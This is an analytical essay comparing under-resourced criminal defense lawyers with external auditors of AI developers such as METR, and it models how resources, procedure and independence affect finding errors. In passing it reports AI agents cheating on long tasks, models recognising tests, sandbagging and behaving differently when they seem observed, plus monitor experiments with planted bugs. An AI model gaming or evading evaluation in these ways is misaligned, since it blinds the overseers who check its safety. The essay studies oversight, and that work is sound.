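# Oversight when the overseer has far fewer resources than the system being overseen

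## Background: criminal defense, scalable oversight and external audits

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies advanced AI agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It had about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). One of the developers it checks is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first six months of 2026, or close to $50 million a day, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), put the company's money on hand at about $131 billion. Donations pay for most of METR's work. It takes no funding from AI companies but makes heavy use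 of free access to their models.

METR is an overseer, meaning a person, body or AI system that checks another party's claims or behavior. Overseers often have less money, skill or information than the party they check. AI auditing is too new to show much about how this affects their ability to find errors, or what could make up for it (METR was founded in 2023). Criminal courts have a longer record. In the United States, the government prosecutes people and also pays for the defense of those who cannot afford a lawyer. It pays some defense lawyers far better than others, and in a few places it has assigned lawyers to defendants almost at random, so researchers can compare the results.

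### The trial as a test of a claim

In an American criminal trial, the prosecution, acting for the state, accuses a particular person of a particular crime and has to prove every element of that crime beyond a reasonable doubt. It calls witnesses and presents physical evidence and expert opinion. The defense can argue that the charge is legally defective, object to inadmissible evidence, cross-examine the prosecution's witnesses, and call other witnesses and experts to contradict them. It does not have to prove innocence, because a reasonable doubt is enough for acquittal. The judge rules on points of law and a jury decides on guilt, or the judge does both if there is no jury.

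Judges and juries in this system investigate very little and instead weigh what the two sides present. A mistaken eyewitness or a botched laboratory test will usually come to light only if the prosecution discloses the problem or the defense investigates, finds it and can explain it to non-experts. Most cases end in a guilty plea rather than a trial, so any testing of the accusation has to happen while the defense lawyer prepares and negotiates.

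In criminal defense, the lawyer is the overseer, even though the defendant is the one on trial, because the lawyer examines the state's claim. The state has the police, the laboratories and usually the larger budget.

### Lawyers for people who cannot pay

Before 1963 a poor defendant in a state court might have to do all this testing alone, as Clarence Earl Gideon did. Florida charged him with breaking into a poolroom with intent to commit a misdemeanor, a felony under state law. He asked for a lawyer, but the trial judge refused because Florida allowed the court to appoint one only in cases that could end in a death sentence. Gideon gave his own opening statement, cross-examined the state's witnesses, called some of his own and argued briefly that he was innocent. The jury convicted him, and he received five years in prison.

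In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer to a defendant who faces a serious charge and cannot pay for one. The decision overruled *Betts v. Brady* (1942), which had nearly identical facts. The Court reasoned that governments spend "vast sums" on prosecution and defendants who can afford it hire the best lawyers they can get, so both evidently regard lawyers as necessities. It also relied on a passage from *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), which said that a layman cannot tell whether a charge is sound or which evidence the court should exclude, so even an innocent one risks conviction because "he does not know how to establish his innocence."

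Florida then retried Gideon, this time with a lawyer, and the jury acquitted him. This is a good illustration but weak evidence, since a different jury might have acquitted him even without a lawyer.

The right has since expanded. *Argersinger v. Hamlin* (1972) extended it to petty offenses that actually lead to jail, and the right also covers some stages before trial, such as preliminary hearings. It ends after the first round of appeals and does not cover people facing deportation or eviction. *Gideon* also left the states to decide how to provide and fund the lawyers, and their systems vary widely. In 2016 the head of Missouri's public defender system, complaining of severe underfunding, tried to assign a criminal case to the governor.

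States and counties provide indigent defense, which is publicly funded representation for poor defendants, mostly in two ways. Public defenders are salaried lawyers in offices that specialize in this work. Appointed counsel are private lawyers whom a court assigns to defendants and the government pays by the case or hour. Many places use both. In a 2000 survey by the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, 80% of the hundred largest counties did so for felony cases.

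Defense resources can differ greatly even within one courthouse. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) describes murder cases in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005, when about 95% of the defendants could not afford a lawyer. The public defenders had a homicide unit of about ten experienced lawyers. Two of them took each case, together with investigators and, where needed, mitigation specialists, who are often social workers and gather evidence for a lighter sentence. Everyone drew a salary. The unit also had a limited fund for expert witnesses, whereas a court-appointed lawyer who wanted an expert had to ask a judge for the money.

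Appointed lawyers received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day of trial. To show how much work a murder case can take, Anderson and Heaton cite a review of federal cases that were eligible for the death penalty but in which prosecutors were not authorized to seek it. The median lawyer time in those cases was 436 hours. A lawyer who spent that long preparing a Philadelphia case for the $2,000 fee would have earned less than $5 an hour.

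### Checking AI systems and the companies that build them

Scalable oversight methods aim to let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They become necessary when checking the work takes skill or time that the supervisor does not have. In MirrorCode, a test that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an AI agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A supervisor can easily run both programs and compare their outputs, but matching outputs do not show how the agent produced the program or how it handles untested inputs. Finding out would mean reading through several weeks' worth of expert work, which most supervisors could not do unaided. When METR looked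 into apparently successful runs on its longer tasks, it found that some involved cheating. One response is to have a second AI system watch the first. The Star describes METR experiments in which a model gets an ordinary coding job plus an instruction to insert a subtle bug, while a separate AI monitor looks for signs of misbehavior. Another response is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides.

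In an external audit, people outside the company check its conduct as well as its models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a rigorous version for the most capable systems. It combines verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true (for instance, how much computing power went into training a model), with a broader evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep access to non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter, but the paper acknowledges that this is not yet feasible.

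METR (2026), for example, reviewed a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The reviewers found that the report did not adequately support this claim. They did not need to show that the risk was high, much as a defense lawyer can show that the evidence is weak without showing who committed the crime.

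### Three gaps

People tend to call an overseer like METR or a lawyer on a flat fee "outmatched," a word that covers at least three different problems.

The resource gap is the difference in money, staff, time and computing power. Philadelphia's appointed lawyers are a fairly clear example. In potential capital cases, the court required them to have experience with serious trials, but they were not paid for their hours and had no budget for experts.

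The capability gap is the difference in skill or intelligence between the overseer and the system being overseen. Gideon had a similar problem at his first trial, and a lawyer solved it at his second. On the Supreme Court's reasoning, an extra month to prepare would not have solved it, because he would not have known what to prepare. It is less clear who could help an overseer if an AI system is better at the task than any available expert. It can also be hard to find out how capable a system is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Some models can recognize a test and may change their behavior in response, and some have deliberately underperformed.

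Oversight also depends on access, meaning what the overseer may see, test and ask about. Even a well-funded and skilled auditor may still learn little about a model that never leaves the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, but some assessors get more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought," the reasoning a model writes out while working toward an answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence that included five passages the public cannot read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

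In October 2026 Anthropic, which had also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation, began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

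An auditor needs to see the evidence and also to convince other people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. So although METR's access had moved closer to Anthropic's, its readers still had far less access than METR did.

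The gaps affect one another. An overseer with more money can hire skilled people, and it often takes a skilled person to know which document to ask for. But a remedy for one gap may do nothing for the others, just as giving overseers six more desks at Anthropic would not make them better at reading code.

### Two kinds of error

An overseer's weakness can lead to two opposite mistakes. A false accusation may stand, as when a court convicts an innocent person or an evaluator declares a harmless model dangerous. Or a true accusation may fail, so that a guilty person goes free or a dangerous model passes its checks. Either mistake is easy to reduce by making more of the other. For example, a court could avoid convicting any innocent person by acquitting everybody.

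Defense lawyers work only against false accusations. A lawyer who wins an acquittal for a guilty client has done the job well but has not necessarily uncovered a mistake by the prosecution. A change in outcomes, such as the lower murder conviction rate that Anderson and Heaton found among the public defenders' clients, is therefore distinct from error detection, which means finding a wrong claim or decision.

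In audits of AI developers, the main danger is missing a real problem, because the claim under test is usually the company's argument that its model is safe enough. An auditor without the means to test that argument will tend to miss its flaws. Auditors can also raise false alarms, but the company has the money, inside knowledge and motive to contest them, and Brundage and colleagues would give it a structured opportunity to correct factual errors.

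## Three views of what a weaker overseer needs

People who want to strengthen a weak overseer disagree about where to start. Some would bring its money and staff closer to those of the party it checks (the resources view). Others would rather change the rules so that the stronger party has to do more of the work of exposing its own mistakes (the procedure view). Still others worry mainly about who picks, pays and can dismiss the overseer (the independence view). Few people hold only one of these views, and the American Bar Association holds at least two, but each suggests a different way to spend additional money.

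### The resources view

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, by the legal scholar Marc Galanter (1974), is the best-known argument that resources decide who wins in court. Galanter divides parties into "one-shotters," who rarely go to court, such as a spouse in a divorce or a person accused of a crime, and "repeat players," who go often, such as insurance companies and prosecutors. In the pure case, a repeat player expects many similar disputes, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests.

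Galanter lists nine advantages that repeat players have. They know what is coming, so they can plan their dealings and build a record that will support them later. They develop expertise, keep specialists at hand and spread the cost over many cases. They get to know the clerks and judges. They have a reputation to protect, which makes their threats credible in bargaining. They can also risk a heavy loss in one case to gain more over a long series, whereas someone facing prison will usually play safe. The other four advantages concern the law itself. Repeat players can lobby for favorable rules, and they can settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. They are better at telling which rules will matter in practice, and they can pay to have those rules enforced.

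American courts do little to offset any of this because they leave the investigating to the parties. Galanter argues that the more a court leaves to the parties, the more it favors the richer and more experienced side.

A specialist defense lawyer who handles hundreds of cases is a repeat player too, which should close most of the gap in expertise. But a prosecutor may make concessions in one case to gain an advantage in another, while a defense lawyer cannot ethically sacrifice one client for the next. The lawyer also arrives after the police have decided what to collect and write down.

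Money and repeat play often go together, but they are different. A wealthy defendant is still a one-shotter, while a homeless alcoholic whom the police arrest every month is a repeat player with hardly any of the advantages. In *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* (1999), Epp reads Galanter as saying that rich parties succeed because they are more likely to be repeat players. If that is right, an overseer would gain more from a permanent staff that audits the same companies every year than from a large grant for a single audit. One-shotters can also band together. One of Galanter's examples is small employers who buy insurance against workers' injury claims, which gives them access to the insurer's claims specialists and lawyers.

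Galanter presented all this as conjecture, but later research broadly fits it. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (Farole, 1999) reports that governments have generally done better in court than businesses, which have done better than individuals. These win rates are poor evidence about the courts' accuracy, though, partly because repeat players choose which cases to pursue, and a party that drops its weak cases will win more often even if the courts make no mistakes. Galanter cites a finding that the U.S. government's lawyers took only about a tenth of their eligible defeats to the Supreme Court, while their opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

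In criminal defense, the resources view is a demand for parity. The American Bar Association (ABA), in its *Ten Principles of a Public Defense Delivery System* (2023), calls for "at least parity of resources" between public defense and prosecution, with full-time defenders paid no less than full-time prosecutors. The words "at least" matter because two offices with identical budgets would still be unequal. Prosecutors can often rely on police departments and state crime laboratories that have their own budgets, while defenders normally have to pay for their own investigations. The ABA adds that many defender offices have much less money than prosecutors even without counting the police, and it cites Bryan Furst's *A Fair Fight*, a 2019 report for the Brennan Center for Justice, on their shortage of investigators and other support staff.

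The case for parity is that if one side cannot afford to look for the other's mistakes, the judge and jury hear untested evidence. But the burden of proof gives the two sides different jobs, so it is not obvious that they need equal resources.

Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, similarly argues that an AI audit team needs expertise matching each role on the development team (Krywko 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). If the developers have a specialist in some part of the work and the auditors do not, he thinks nobody can audit that part.

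This claim is narrower than parity because it concerns kinds of skill, not the number of people, so a team of 40 might cover a company of several thousand. The requirement would still be hard to meet, since a team of six, like the one METR has placed at Anthropic, could cover every role only if each member covered many. Chiodo's argument also assumes that checking work takes the same expertise as producing it, which people who rely on procedure would dispute.

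### The procedure view

An overseer has to check whether the other party's work is sound, but it does not have to repeat that work. With good rules, checking can take far fewer resources.

The burden of proof is the most familiar of these rules. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. An AI developer would bear it, as the prosecution does in a criminal trial, if it had to show that a model was safe before releasing it. If an auditor couldn't confirm the developer's argument, that would then count against release, whereas without such a rule the developer could go ahead.

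A duty to disclose addresses a weaker overseer's lack of access to information. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must hand over evidence that favors the accused and is material to guilt or punishment. A defense lawyer with no investigator cannot search the police's files, so the rule gives that job to the prosecution, which can do it with little extra work.

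Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while with pencil and paper. Confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds, however capable or dishonest the person who supplied the answer. People who work on scalable oversight hope to make more tasks easier to check than to do, for example through debate, where each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors in a form the judge can follow. Theorems show that this can work for idealized judges and debaters.

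Galanter, whose essay contributed much to the resources view, also thought that the richer party would have less of an advantage before a more active court or similar institution, one that investigates, gathers evidence and monitors whether people obey its decisions. California's Industrial Accident Commission worked roughly like this in its early days. It told injured workers about their rights and filed their applications. Its medical bureau checked their records, and its officials conducted their cases at the hearing. Workers could get their benefits at almost no cost and without much skill. But Galanter observed that American agencies of this kind tend to return to the passive style of a court, and he expected lawyers to resist attempts to make courts more active.

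A more basic problem is that somebody has to use the rules. Galanter describes a study of the landlord-tenant court in Detroit after a change in the law gave tenants new defenses, including one for cases where the landlord had broken the lease. Tenants raised the new defenses in only 3% of cases, although the researchers thought many more had valid ones. Landlords got everything they asked for in 97% of cases. The change made the procedure much fairer on paper, but it made little difference to tenants who had no lawyer and did not know what to say, and judges did not ordinarily question the landlord on their behalf.

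The Detroit figures weaken the case for some procedures more than others. A right that a tenant has to invoke does little for someone who has never heard of it, but a burden of proof could help even a silent tenant if the judge insisted that the landlord meet it. Disclosure is limited because the party with something to hide usually decides what to hand over. The lower levels of audit assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe have the same limitation.

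### The independence view

A skilled, well-funded overseer may still have an incentive not to look very hard. Galanter saw this danger in criminal defense. A defendant typically goes through the court once, but the lawyer works with the same prosecutors, judges and clerks all the time and needs their cooperation to make a living. He concluded that the lawyer's permanent "client" was often the court or the opposing side. Overloaded courts want to clear cases, so a lawyer who wants to stay on good terms with a court may feel some pressure to settle quickly.

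The first of the ABA's ten principles is meant to cut this dependence. It would give judges no more authority over public defense lawyers than they have over prosecutors or privately hired lawyers. A nonpartisan board would oversee the defense system, and no judges, prosecutors, police or current defense providers could serve on it. The ABA's standards also bar judges from selecting the chief defender or choosing lawyers for particular cases, and they allow dismissal only for good cause. In *Concerning Public Defender Selection*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) likewise says active judges and prosecutors should have no part in choosing, keeping or removing public defense leaders.

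The way lawyers are paid can distort their work even when nobody interferes with it. The ABA opposes flat fees because they reward lawyers for doing as little as possible. It cites a 2013 Washington State case in which a federal court found that a flat-fee contract paid so little that even a short first meeting with a client would probably wipe out the profit. Low pay was part of the problem there, as the resources view would explain. But even a generous flat fee rewards doing less, because the lawyer works each extra hour unpaid. The appointed lawyers in Philadelphia faced this problem as well as a small budget.

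Supporters of independence claim that it makes verdicts more accurate as well as fairer. The National Association for Public Defense argues in its 2020 policy statement that the adversary system needs independent defenders to work reliably and produce "valid results." The association is an interested party, and it asserts this in a call for reform, not a study. The claim would be difficult to test because places that protect their defenders from judges may also fund them better.

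According to a newsletter by Peter Wagner of the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, 16 American states had no agency to oversee public defense as recently as 2017, and more than half of the existing agencies lacked independence.

AI auditors face the same pressures. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish what they found. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, said the arrangement was likely to produce "cultural capture." Both also objected to the company's right to redact findings. Amodei had said that Anthropic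 could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable, but Edwards still expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

This shows that access and independence can conflict, not that METR's team has been lenient with Anthropic. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a similar trade-off: auditors who see technical information can give better assurance but create more security risk, and keeping the work in-house reduces that risk but raises more doubts about independence than hiring an outside firm.

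Those who emphasize resources reply that an independent overseer with no money cannot check much. Marea Beeman of the National Legal Aid & Defender Association made this point to Law360 in *Right To Counsel Fights Turn Poor Defendants Into Plaintiffs*. Missouri pays for all of its public defense at the state level, as reformers often recommend, yet its spending per resident is among the lowest in the country. Beeman thought that no way of organizing or funding the work was perfect and that "it all depends on how it's resourced."

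### A simple model of detection

The simple arithmetic model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how money, skill and procedure affect the chance of catching a mistake.

Suppose a case file or a safety report contains N places where something could be wrong, and k of them really are flawed. The overseer can afford n checks and picks a place at random each time. When it looks at a flawed place, it recognizes the flaw with probability q, which stands for skill. A single check then succeeds with probability qk/N. All n checks fail with probability (1 − qk/N)^n, so the chance of finding at least one flaw is

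1 − (1 − qk/N)^n

The table gives the chance of finding at least one of 5 flaws among 1,000 places, for an expert who recognizes every flaw and for a novice who recognizes one in ten.

| Number of checks | Expert (q = 1) | Novice (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 9.5% |
| 400 | 86.5% | 18.1% |
| 600 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

In this model, an expert who can make only 20 checks does about as well as a novice who can make 200, because cutting skill by nine-tenths reduces performance as much as cutting the number of checks by nine-tenths. An overseer short of both skill and checks has about a 1% chance of success.

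Extra checks help the expert less and less, because a check matters only if all the earlier ones have failed. The first 200 raise the chance of success from zero to 63%, the next 200 add about 23 percentage points, and the 200 after that add about 9. So a modest budget may provide most of the benefit, and full parity may be a poor use of money. For the novice, each check is still worth almost as much as the one before.

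These diminishing returns depend on the goal, however. One serious flaw may be enough for a defense lawyer, because it can create reasonable doubt. An auditor who wants to declare a model safe would need to know about all five flaws, and the expert's chance of finding them all in 200 checks is less than one in a thousand.

The model probably overestimates the novice. It treats every miss as bad luck, so a second look at the same flaw might succeed. But a lawyer who has never heard of a certain kind of laboratory error will miss it the second time too, and more money for checking will help only if it pays for someone who knows about such errors. Chiodo's argument for matching roles is strongest here, because a missing specialist can mean that q is zero for a whole area of the work.

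In practice, an experienced overseer first checks the places where things usually go wrong, rather than choosing at random, so skill can reduce the number of checks needed as well as make each one more reliable. Experience helps less with new kinds of failure. In Krywko's article, Chiodo recommends sampling an AI model's behavior when the model has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, replies that sampling random interactions does not let people anticipate problems.

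The formula does not include the other party's budget. If that party did nothing to interfere, the overseer would need only enough money to do the checks, however much richer its opponent was. But a rich party can use its money to make checking harder, for example by adding volume. If a company pads its 1,000 places with 9,000 harmless ones, the expert's chance with 200 checks falls from 63% to 9.5%, the same drop as if the expert had lost nine-tenths of their skill. A tired reader who starts to skim will do worse still. Chiodo says that giving auditors a million documents is no better than giving them nothing, and that they mainly need access to people.

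A rich party can also lower q directly by concealing its flaws, such as by burying a bad test result in a technical appendix. With AI systems, this can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on who appears to be talking to them. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the change harder to spot. Evaluators who work inside a company and use its accounts could be especially likely to see this more careful behavior.

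This is the resources view's best argument for parity rather than merely adequate funding. If the stronger party can keep adding material more cheaply than the overseer can check it, no fixed budget will stay adequate for long. Galanter's repeat players do something similar when they build a record in advance.

A good procedural rule can help an overseer as much as a tenfold increase in budget. Suppose a disclosure rule makes the company list the 100 places on which its argument depends, and all five flaws are on the list. An expert with only 20 checks then has a 64% chance of finding one, slightly better than 200 checks would give without the list. But if the company leaves the five flaws off, an overseer who checks only the list has no chance of finding them and is worse off than one who ignores it. So someone has to spend part of the budget on checking places that are not on the list.

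To account for independence, we also need the probability that the overseer reports a flaw it has found. Suppose that half the time, out of loyalty or fear of losing the job, the overseer suppresses whatever it has found. The expert's 63% then falls to 32%, and more checks can't raise it above 50%. Bad incentives may also reduce the number of checks. The lawyer on a flat fee decides how many to make, and may make only 20 when the budget would cover 200.

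### Where the views disagree

All three views can be expressed in one formula, so they differ mostly about facts, including whether resources change outcomes at all. If the resources view is right, defendants with better-funded lawyers should fare better than similar defendants with worse-funded ones. If they don't, either the extra money buys little checking or the result depends on something else. Testing this takes something close to random assignment, because rich and poor defendants differ in many other ways. Even then, better-paid lawyers often have different incentives too, so the same result may support more than one view.

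Even if outcomes change, the overseer may not have caught more errors. A lawyer can get a client a shorter sentence by bargaining well or presenting a sympathetic life story, without finding anything wrong with the evidence. An AI auditor could learn very little from that. The most direct evidence about auditing comes from cases where the prosecution's claim was false and someone later showed that it was.

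People who favor procedures need to show that their rules still work when the person using them is weak. Anyone who can do arithmetic can multiply 83 by 97, but Detroit's new defenses did not work for tenants without lawyers. Whether a debate or a safety report helps a weak overseer of AI depends largely on which of these examples it resembles more, and on whether that changes as the systems become more capable.

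Finally, an overseer needs funding, and the source can compromise its independence. The state pays for public defense and also brings the prosecution. AI companies could easily afford to pay their auditors, but they are the ones being audited. METR has used donations to avoid taking the companies' money, but it still relies on the companies for access. For public defense, the ABA recommends that the state provide the money and an independent board govern. It is unclear whether a legislature or a company will keep funding an overseer generously after the overseer has embarrassed it.

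## Whether better-resourced defense lawyers change case outcomes

Since April 1993, Philadelphia has assigned every fifth poor defendant charged with murder to the public defender's office and the rest to appointed lawyers. Anderson and Heaton used this rule to compare outcomes for 3,157 people charged between 1994 and 2005. They estimate that having a public defender cut the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

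### The one-in-five rule

Before the rule, the office represented nearly all of the city's poor defendants except those charged with murder. That exception apparently protected private lawyers' business and judges' power to assign the cases. When the office proposed taking some murder cases in the 1980s, the city's bar association objected. The one-in-five split, which nobody designed as an experiment, came after both the bar and the courts had changed leaders.

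The assignment process works well as an experiment because it leaves little to anyone's judgment. Soon after an arrest, a magistrate spends two or three minutes deciding whether the defendant can afford a lawyer. A clerk keeps a log book of the murder defendants who can't, and sends every fifth one to the public defender. The strength of the evidence therefore shouldn't affect which lawyer a defendant gets. Anderson and Heaton found that the defendants sent to the public defender and the others on the list had similar ages, neighborhoods and criminal records, with about as many differences as chance would produce.

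Many defendants later changed lawyers, however. Of the 480 assigned to the public defender, only 59.2% still had one at their formal arraignment. Some had hired a private lawyer, and in other cases the office had a conflict of interest, for example because it had once represented a witness. Court staff gave the office other cases to replace the ones it lost, which is largely why 15.5% of the 2,677 defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers had a public defender by arraignment.

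Anderson and Heaton used a method called instrumental variables to account for the switching. They compared everyone the clerk had assigned to the public defender with everyone else, regardless of who represented them later, and then scaled up the difference. Of those assigned to appointed lawyers, 26.2% received life sentences, against 19.5% of those assigned to the public defender, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. But assignment raised the share who actually had a public defender by only 43.7 points (59.2 minus 15.5). If assignment mattered only because it changed people's lawyers, having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by 6.7 divided by 0.437, or about 15 points. This is the effect on defendants whose lawyer depended on the clerk's log book.

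The table shows Anderson and Heaton's preferred estimates next to those from an ordinary regression. The preferred estimates also adjust for criminal history, the charges and other recorded facts. A dagger marks results that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Outcome | Average for those assigned appointed lawyers | Effect of a public defender, using random assignment | Effect according to ordinary regression |
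|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points | −3.0 points |
| Number of guilty charges | 2.36 | −0.24 | −0.20† |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points† | +1.1 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points† | −4.6 points† |
| Expected time served | 11.0 years | −2.6 years† | −0.7 years† |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | +21.3 points† | +13.5 points† |

The ordinary regression compares defendants by the lawyer they had at arraignment and adjusts for what the records contain, without using the log book. It shows no effect on murder convictions, and its estimate of the effect on life sentences is less than a third of the one based on the log book.

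This regression can't adjust for the many things the records leave out, such as how good the evidence was or whether a defendant's family could raise the money for a private lawyer. Most of the public defenders' clients in this comparison also came from outside the random fifth. The percentages above imply that about 415 did, compared with about 284 from within it, and many of those 415 were replacement cases, which no rotation had selected. If the office tended to get harder cases, they could offset the benefit of its better work and make it look as if its lawyers had no effect. Most earlier research on defense lawyers relied on this kind of regression, so the small effects it often found are weak evidence that lawyers don't matter.

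Simply comparing the office's clients with other defendants can be misleading about death sentences. No client whom the office represented at trial has ever been sentenced to death, while more than 74 defendants with other lawyers have been since 1994. But in both of the randomly assigned groups, 1.3% of defendants were sentenced to death. Death sentences were too rare for Anderson and Heaton to tell whether the office prevented any.

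The result on murder convictions is the least secure of the three headline results. The conviction rates in the two assigned groups were 56.5% and 54.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and scaling it up gives only 5 percentage points. The adjustments raise the estimate to 11 points, but it is no longer statistically significant after Anderson and Heaton correct for having tested many outcomes. The results on life sentences and time served hold with or without the adjustments and remain statistically significant after the correction.

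Public defenders seem to have helped their clients mainly by negotiating better plea deals. About 80% of defendants were convicted of something whichever kind of lawyer they had, but the public defenders' clients were much more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton think these clients avoided murder convictions and life sentences by admitting to lesser charges, while appointed lawyers took similar clients to trial and won few extra acquittals. The public defenders may also have been better at trials, or at choosing which cases to try. In 89 cases with two defendants, one with each kind of lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted of all charges, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients.

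### What else differed in Philadelphia

To find out why the results differed so much, Anderson and Heaton interviewed three judges, four current or recent public defenders and 13 lawyers who took appointments. Anderson had worked from 1996 to 2004 for the organization that runs the public defender's office, which is more of a concern for the interviews than for the court data. They came to think that appointed lawyers prepared less, for several reasons.

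The fees were low, and they also rewarded the wrong work. Lawyers received a flat fee for preparation but were paid more for each day of trial, so five days in court could pay as much as all the preparation. Persuading a frightened client to accept a deal can take many hours of talking with the client and the family, and those hours earned nothing extra. One appointed lawyer told the interviewers that time with the client was "highly overrated." Lawyers could also accept any number of cases, and the few willing to work at these rates tended to take too many.

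The public defenders were on salary, so they could spend those hours, and a mental health expert routinely examined every client. When appointed lawyers asked a judge to pay for an expert, the judge sometimes refused. One appointed lawyer said in 2001 that courts would often approve $500, but a good medical expert cost at least $2,500 a day.

A lawyer working alone can come to believe that a case is stronger than it is, which one appointed lawyer described as "defense lawyer syndrome." A colleague who knows the file can talk the lawyer out of it, which may partly explain why the public defenders, who worked in pairs, settled more cases.

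Finally, judges chose the appointed lawyers, and they had reasons not to choose the most thorough ones. Pennsylvania was the only state that left counties to pay the whole cost of indigent defense, so in Philadelphia the money came out of the court's own budget. Thorough lawyers also file more motions and call more witnesses, which slows a crowded court. In the early 1990s, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that judges were giving murder cases to political allies and relatives. Most of the people Anderson and Heaton interviewed thought this had become much less common, partly because fewer lawyers wanted the work. But one recalled a judge reappointing a lawyer after a colleague warned that the lawyer was hopeless. At least one appointed lawyer denied that wanting more appointments affected anyone's work.

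People have raised this concern outside Philadelphia too. *Pay to Play* (2020), a law review article on campaign finance and the right to counsel, calls the influence of political donations on criminal defense "corrosive."

Anderson and Heaton lacked the data to calculate what the public defender's office spent on each case. Even with that figure, they could not have said how much of the benefit came from money, because defendants assigned to the office through the clerk's log book got lawyers who had salaries, colleagues, experts and independence from judges all at once. A city that doubled its flat fees and changed nothing else might reduce life sentences by much less than 62%. The result fits the resources view and the independence view about equally well.

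### Courts with smaller differences in pay

Evidence from other courts can partly separate these explanations, because appointed lawyers there worked under better conditions. In federal courts, private "panel" lawyers earn an hourly rate and share the work with salaried public defenders. *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel* (Iyengar, 2007) examined about 45,000 cases from 1997 to 2001. Districts are supposed to divide cases between the two groups at random. Iyengar dropped a district's cases for any year in which facts such as the defendant's race or offense predicted the type of lawyer.

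Nearly 97% of these defendants were found guilty, so lawyers had little room to affect the conviction rate. Panel lawyers' clients were only 0.3 percentage points more likely to be convicted, but their sentences were about five months longer in a direct comparison and nearly eight months longer in a calculation that treats pleas and trials separately. The difference ranged from about five months for violent crimes to 17 months for weapons crimes, while for immigration offenses panel lawyers' clients received shorter sentences. Bargaining again accounted for a large part of the difference. Panel lawyers were 8 percentage points less likely to get a plea to a lesser charge, which is often the only way to avoid a mandatory sentence.

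For three districts in California and Arizona, Iyengar also had information about the individual lawyers. The panel lawyers there had less experience on average and had attended lower-ranked law schools. Experience, law school rank, caseloads, and how far pay fell below the local market rate together accounted for more than half of the gap in sentences. This suggests that the gap exists partly because salaried offices have better lawyers, although three districts are a small sample and places with better pay may differ in other ways.

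Panel lawyers cost less per hour than public defenders, but Iyengar estimates that they cost the government about $5,800 more per case, or $61 million a year. They took longer and went to trial more often, which is expensive. The estimate leaves out the cost of hiring public defenders, their benefits and any idle time, so public defenders could save less than this or even cost more than panel lawyers.

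Salaried lawyers can also have too many cases. In the same three districts, heavier caseloads were associated with more convictions and longer sentences for public defenders' clients. Panel lawyers' clients received shorter sentences when caseloads were heavier, perhaps because these less experienced lawyers benefited from dealing with the same prosecutors more often. Iyengar's caseload measure was rough, since it left out panel lawyers' private work.

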